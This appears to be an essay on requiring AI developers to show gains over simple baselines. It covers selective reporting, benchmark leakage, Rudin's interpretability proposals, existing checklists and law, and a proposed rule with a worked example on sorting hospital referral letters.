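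Selective reporting is harder to detect from a single paper. Suppose a system is truly better than its baseline on five benchmarks and worse on five others, and its developers publish only the first five. A tester who reruns those five will confirm every gain, and adding more test items to them won't reveal the unpublished results. Stoltz and colleagues point out that developers usually choose both the benchmarks and the competing models, and often rerun those models themselves.

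To estimate how common selective reporting is, McGreivy and Hakim compared the 76 papers that claimed a speed advantage with 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, a method researchers know is slower than standard solvers. Among the 76, 80% reported in the abstract how fast the method was or how much computation it needed, compared with 8% of the 60. Only 12% of the 60 reported this anywhere in the paper. Some researchers may have cared about other uses of the method or seen no need to repeat a known weakness, so not all of the difference is concealment. But a reader who relied on the published speed comparisons would get far too favorable a picture of neural solvers.

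Research on SMOTE, a technique that creates artificial examples of a rare class to help a model learn it, shows a similar pattern. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) examined 69 studies that proposed a method, and 68 named their own method the best overall, though those methods can't all be better than one another. Whenever a later study included an earlier winner, it ranked that method below its own. The one study that found no advantage over simple baselines was also the only one with a plan registered in advance, but a single study can't show that registration made the difference.

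General-purpose systems often have no simple baseline. A tester can build a simple classifier to sort emails or a linear model to predict sales, but no simple program can do both and also write code. Even for a single task, a baseline usually needs training data. Without it, the automatic baselines of Ellington and colleagues recovered little of the published models' advantage. In practice, developers compare a new general-purpose system with an older one.

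A comparison with the previous model can show progress without showing whether either model is worth using for a particular job. In recommendation research, for example, several papers used neural collaborative filtering as a strong baseline, but in the 2019 reruns it lost to simple methods on one dataset and to a linear model on another. For a general-purpose system, the best remedy is to divide the claim into specific tasks and build a simple baseline wherever possible. A system that loses to a fitted classifier by two points may still be the better choice for someone who has no labeled data.

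### Where complexity won

Protein structure prediction is the clearest success. In the CASP challenge, groups predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold won by a wide margin in 2020, and it couldn't have done so by memorizing the answers, because they weren't public. AlphaFold could learn from related proteins with known shapes, but it can also draw on these when people use it for a new protein. Later tests on published structures lack this protection, so testers need to check whether the structures, or very similar ones, were in the training data.

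McGreivy and Hakim recommend challenges like CASP for other sciences. Each challenge should pose a problem that is unsolved or very tedious to solve by standard methods. People should be able to verify the solutions, and scientists should agree that solving the problem would be valuable. With no established solver to beat, developers can't exaggerate their gain by comparing against a slow one.

Results in medicine are less uniform. Hu and colleagues conclude that machine learning is clearly superior for images and free text, but that its gains on tables of patient data are inconsistent. Clinical tables often have few patients, few useful variables and a lot of noise, which suits logistic regression. A result on one kind of data is therefore weak evidence about the other, even within the same hospital. Researchers still need to rule out shortcuts like the X-ray labels before accepting the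 advantage on images.

Some large gains also hold up when rerun. In Yang and Wang's audit, one network that produces a finished design in a single step had a reported speed advantage of about 10,000-fold. At equal quality on their computer, it was 16,000-fold to 17,000-fold. The classical algorithm in the comparison came from the network's article and needed more than 4,600 structural analyses, so a better algorithm might narrow the gap. Another network reportedly made an optimization 1.16 times as fast, and the audit measured 1.145 times.

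Early negative results can also go out of date. The studies in which linear models beat neural networks at forecasting, and tree ensembles beat them on tables, mostly tested networks trained separately for each dataset. Newer foundation models are first trained on a large collection of time series or tables, and their developers have claimed that they outperform linear models and tree ensembles. The earlier studies can't refute these claims because they tested a different kind of model.

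Recent wins by pretrained forecasting models need a leakage check that older comparisons didn't. A model may have been trained on the same public series used to test it. Even if it wasn't, its training data may have included other series from the same months. If that data shows travel collapsing in one city during a pandemic, it can help the model forecast the collapse in another city, while a linear model fitted only to earlier data lacks that information. Testing on events after pretraining ended avoids both problems.

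Developers can pretrain a model for tabular data on artificial tables, which prevents it from memorizing real test tables. They may still have used public benchmark scores to choose between versions, so the fairest test would use tables collected after they chose the final version and compare the model with a tuned tree ensemble.

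## Writing the requirement as a rule and enforcing it

Audits usually come years after a claim, when buyers and other researchers have already relied on it. A rule could require developers to run the comparison first. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) proposed two such rules for fields like criminal justice and medicine.

### Rudin's two proposals

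Rudin calls a model a black box if people can't follow how it works, either because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin's stronger proposal is that "no black box should be deployed" for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require an organization that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are, which is close to the weak form of the baseline requirement. The stronger proposal goes further than the strong form of that requirement because it restricts the use of a system as well as claims about it.

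Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with three rules that a program called CORELS found in the data. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, COMPAS and the three rules had similar rates of true and false positives.

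COMPAS's longer form also leaves more room for data-entry errors, which this comparison may not capture. If staff mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one error, compared with 3% for a form with three entries.

Rudin thinks the hardest objection to overcome is commercial, because a company that charges for each prediction could lose its business to a free model with three rules. Rudin suggests paying the creators of interpretable models a lump sum and releasing the models to the public, but concedes that an overly broad rule could drive companies out of fields where they might do some good. Interpretable models can also take more expertise and computing to build. Rudin replies that an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model when the stakes are high, though many organizations have no analyst with the right training.

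Some people defend secrecy because it prevents gaming. Rudin answers that if a score measures the right thing, people who try to raise it will improve in the way it is meant to encourage, as when a borrower becomes more creditworthy. That is true of only some inputs. A money launderer who learns that a bank checks transfers above a certain amount can avoid the check by splitting a large transfer into small ones. Even then, the bank could report how accurate an interpretable model is without publishing the model's rules.

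Another argument for black boxes is that they find patterns people would miss. Rudin thinks a well-built interpretable model might find the same ones. The stronger proposal doesn't depend on this, because it would still allow a black box that predicts better. Rudin also says she has never seen a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box. Her experience comes from fields such as criminal justice, energy and finance, where much of the data fits in tables, so it is weaker evidence about medical images.

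A regulator would still have to decide who must prove what. If the regulator has to show that an interpretable model is just as good, sellers benefit from tests too small to settle the question, but the same tests hurt sellers if they have to show that the black box is better. Rudin puts the burden on the organizations that produce black boxes, which makes sense because they have the data and can afford a larger test. The weaker proposal relies on the threat of criticism if a company builds a poor interpretable model, but that threat has no force unless outsiders have the data to build a better one.

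### How developers could game the rule

Anyone drafting a baseline requirement faces six choices, and each creates an opportunity for gaming.

| Choice | How a developer could game it | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks and tunes the baseline | Choose one that will lose, or tune it badly | Let a rival team build another, and use the stronger one |
| When to fix the baseline and measure | Try several, then report the most flattering | Require public registration before the test |
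| Who holds the test items | Train on them, or drop the awkward ones | Give new items to an outside body |
| What margin counts | Call any tiny gain an advance | Fix the margin and the test size in advance |
| Whether failure blocks the claim | Disclose the baseline's score in a footnote | Require both scores in the same sentence |
| When to retest | Keep an old score for a changed system | Tie the claim to one version and give it an expiry date |

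A rival team has the opposite incentive. It could build a baseline as elaborate as the claimed system and call it simple, so the rule needs to cap the team's time and computing budget and require open code. The developer should be free to enter a baseline too, in case the rival does careless work.

For research papers, nobody could recruit enough rival teams. Submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, rose from 11,603 in 2025 to 19,525 in 2026, according to figures from Ellington and colleagues. Their automatic builder could replace a rival team, but developers could game that too. A developer who writes the task documentation could leave out the kind of advice that made such a difference on the finger-force task. An outside body should write the documentation, fix the prompt and the number of attempts, and use practice data to choose among the attempts. An attempt that crashes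 should not count as a baseline that lost.

Registration fails if developers can file many plans and publish only the one that succeeded, perhaps by luck. The register therefore has to list every plan under the developer's name, with its result or a note that the result is missing.

Developers may also try to change the test itself. Reiter (2025), a critic of benchmark-driven claims, accuses large developers of tweaking even well-designed benchmarks and leaderboard rules to raise their scores. An outside body can prevent this by keeping control of the test items and the scoring program. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a government program that will do this, using blind test data and starting with models that handle both images and text.

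Blind test items may not stay blind if the evaluator sends them to a model on the developer's servers, because the developer then receives the questions, though not the answers. The evaluator needs either a guarantee that the developer won't keep the questions or a copy of the model to run on its own computers. Without either, it should use each item only once. It should also limit the number of submissions, because every returned score reveals a little about the test.

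### What existing checklists, guidance and law require

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rejects papers without review if they lack a completed checklist. None of the checklist's 16 items requires a comparison with a simple baseline. The guidance mentions baselines only in the part about releasing code: "Main experimental results include your new method and baselines." Researchers can also answer "no" to an item if they justify it, and this is generally "not grounds for rejection".

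The NeurIPS (2026) paper template warns that reviewers will look unfavorably on a "no" to the checklist question about whether the main claims match the paper's contributions. NeurIPS also tells reviewers to consider whether claims are "well supported", so a reviewer can still demand a baseline, but whether that happens depends on who reviews the paper. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) tested whether a language model could help researchers with the checklist, but such help can't make up for a missing question.

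*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to a baseline requirement. Its 32-item checklist for science based on machine learning includes "Justification that model comparisons are against appropriate baselines". The guidance warns that a baseline may be weak if researchers didn't select it by the same methods as their own model, and it tells them to explain how they trained and optimized the baseline. But an appropriate baseline doesn't have to be simple, and researchers and referees can decide which items are relevant. The checklist is also meant for scientific findings, so it doesn't cover papers that mainly propose a new machine-learning method, like most at NeurIPS.

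Official guidance on benchmarks doesn't impose a requirement either. NIST describes its draft, AI 800-2, as a step toward "voluntary adoption" of good practices. NAAIMES (2026) doesn't cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator could follow it closely and still have no rule for deciding whether a claimed gain is real. It also doesn't cover testing whether a model's safeguards can be broken.

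The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary too. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to "state-of-the-art model evaluations" of the most capable models. The Code's list of possible methods includes studies of how much a model helps people, which normally have a control group. But the Code doesn't require a simple baseline, and the chapter deals with serious risks rather than advertised gains.

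The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against misleading advertising. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found the detector 53% accurate on general-purpose text. The resulting order bars Workado from making claims about effectiveness without "competent and reliable evidence".

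The order doesn't require a baseline, and the FTC didn't need one to show that 53% is far below the advertised 98%. A baseline would still have helped buyers. If people wrote half of the test texts, a coin toss would score 50%, so the detector would beat chance by only 3 percentage points instead of the 48 implied by the advertising. Competent evidence for a claim such as "more accurate than other detectors" would presumably have to include a comparison, but the order doesn't specify which detectors a company must include or how well it must tune them.

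Checklists can change behavior even without strict enforcement. Kapoor and colleagues report that about half of the papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2018 came with the code and data needed to reproduce their results. In 2019 the conference introduced a checklist that recommended but did not require sharing both, and the share of papers that did so rose to over 75%. Some of the increase might have happened anyway, since attitudes to sharing code were changing, but a question about simple baselines would be easy to add to a checklist.

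### Footnotes, secrecy and audit trails

Disclosing a problem with a flattering score has worked poorly when the score stays in the headline. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5, which reported a score on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro with the note that "labs have noted evidence of memorization". Anthropic added a similar footnote for Claude Opus 4.7, and both companies kept advertising the scores.

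Ganhotra therefore proposes the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a score would also have to publish:

- how people reviewed the benchmark, and what they removed
- any requirements that the tests check but the tasks don't mention
- what the benchmark's builders did to limit leakage
- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on any cleaner subset

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026 as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation five months later, after an audit found that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. OpenAI didn't publish which tasks were broken, so other developers can't recalculate their scores on the remaining 70%, and nobody can check whether a system's lead over its baseline came from the broken ones. Scores on the public tasks had also risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so a yearly retest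 would have been too slow.

Ganhotra wants the same standard for companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on one of these, compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4, without describing the tasks or testing other companies' models. By the usual rule of thumb for paired comparisons, the margin of error on this 4.6-point gain would be about nine points with 100 tasks and about two with 2,000. Publishing the number of tasks would reveal no secrets and would let readers judge whether chance could explain the gain.

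An audit trail doesn't replace a baseline, because a carefully reviewed benchmark can still compare a new system with a weak one. It also depends on honest reporting, and Angulo and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't verify the answers on their disclosure form. They make the useful suggestion that companies give a reason for every "unknown". Being unable to find out is a good excuse, but failing to check or refusing to share a known answer is not.

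A matched comparison is possible even when a model is secret. An outside evaluator can run a closed model through its ordinary interface, keep the raw answers, and publish scores without seeing the model's weights or training data. The evaluator also has to be independent. Rudin likens the sellers of black boxes to the agencies that rated mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, which didn't suffer the consequences of their mistakes. An evaluator whom developers choose and pay would be in much the same position. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, with no say over who tests their system and no veto over the results.

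An automatic baseline for a table of data takes half an hour on an ordinary computer, while a single run of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost between about $17,000 and $50,000. A sensible rule would therefore require the most testing for claims that affect many people or large purchases, and let smaller developers use automatic baselines.

Checking old work also takes a lot of time. Kapoor and colleagues describe two journal editors who spent 13 months trying to reproduce 12 papers and succeeded with seven. They also cite a survey of 1,792 papers whose researchers had promised to share their data on request. For 93% of the papers, they didn't. Developers should therefore deposit code, settings and raw answers when they make a claim, rather than promise to supply them later.

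### A model rule

This version of the rule restricts only the claims developers make. They can still sell systems that fail the tests, since a system can be worth buying if it is cheaper or easier to use. For high-stakes decisions, a regulator could add Rudin's stronger proposal.

1. The rule covers any public claim that an AI system is more accurate, more capable or safer than an alternative.
2. Before the test, the developer publicly registers the wording of the claim, the system's version, the measure, the number of items, the smallest gain that would matter, and a stress test.
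3. An independent team builds a trivial predictor and at least one simple baseline, with the same data as the developer, a fixed budget and open code. If the system contains a pretrained model, one baseline must be that model with a plain prompt. The developer may enter a baseline too. The baseline that does best on practice items goes forward to the test.
4. An outside body holds the test items, which should be newer than both sides' training data. If they aren't, it records who may have seen them and gives a reason for every "unknown".
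5. An evaluator whom the developer did not choose runs both sides under the same conditions, on the test and the stress test. The evaluator publishes the scores, costs and number of each kind of error, whatever the result, and keeps the raw answers for later checks.
6. The developer may claim a gain only if the whole 95% interval for the gap is above zero and leakage can't explain it. The claim must give both scores in the same sentence and mention if the true gain may be too small to matter. If the stress test doesn't confirm the gain, the claim must name the conditions in which it appeared.
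7. The right to make the claim ends after six months, when the developer changes the system, or when someone finds a serious fault in the test. Anyone may submit a stronger simple baseline for the next test.

For an ordinary research paper, an automatic builder could replace the independent team, and a referee could check the registered plan. The six-month limit is a judgment based on how quickly SWE-Bench Pro went out of date. A field that changes more slowly could use a longer limit.

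### Applying it to an invented claim

Suppose a company advertises software that uses a language model to sort hospital referral letters into urgent and routine "more accurately than simpler tools". In the company's own test, the software scored 91% and a keyword filter scored 84%.

The company registers the claim with accuracy as the measure and two points as the smallest gain that would matter. The independent team builds a classifier that counts words and tries the same language model with a plain prompt. The plain prompt does better on practice letters, so it becomes the baseline. The outside body collects 2,000 new letters from one hospital and, for the stress test, 1,000 from another. All the letters are newer than the training data, and neither side has web access during the test.

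| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Company's software | 90.5% | 86.0% |
| Language model with a plain prompt | 89.0% | 86.5% |
| Letters only the software sorts correctly | 110 | 60 |
| Letters only the baseline sorts correctly | 80 | 65 |
| Gap, with 95% interval | 1.5 points (0.15 to 2.85) | −0.5 points (−2.7 to 1.7) |

The software's advertised lead of seven points shrinks to 1.5 against a better baseline. At the first hospital, 30% of the letters are urgent, so calling every letter routine would score 70%. The plain prompt achieves about 93% of the software's gain over that 70%.

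The company can still claim a gain at the first hospital, because the whole interval is above zero, but it must add that the gain may be less than two points, the smallest gain it registered as meaningful. The result at the second hospital is not settled, so the company can't advertise a general advantage over simpler tools. It could say: "On new letters from one hospital, our software sorted 90.5% correctly, compared with 89.0% for the same language model with a plain prompt. This gain may be too small to matter, and a test at a second hospital did not confirm it."

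The published error counts also give buyers reason for caution. Suppose the software missed 70 of the 600 urgent letters at the first hospital and the baseline missed 64. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the software's higher accuracy would still come entirely from marking fewer routine letters as urgent. This saves staff time but doesn't help the patients whose urgent letters it missed. To claim that its software is better at finding urgent cases, the company would have to register that measure and run a new test.
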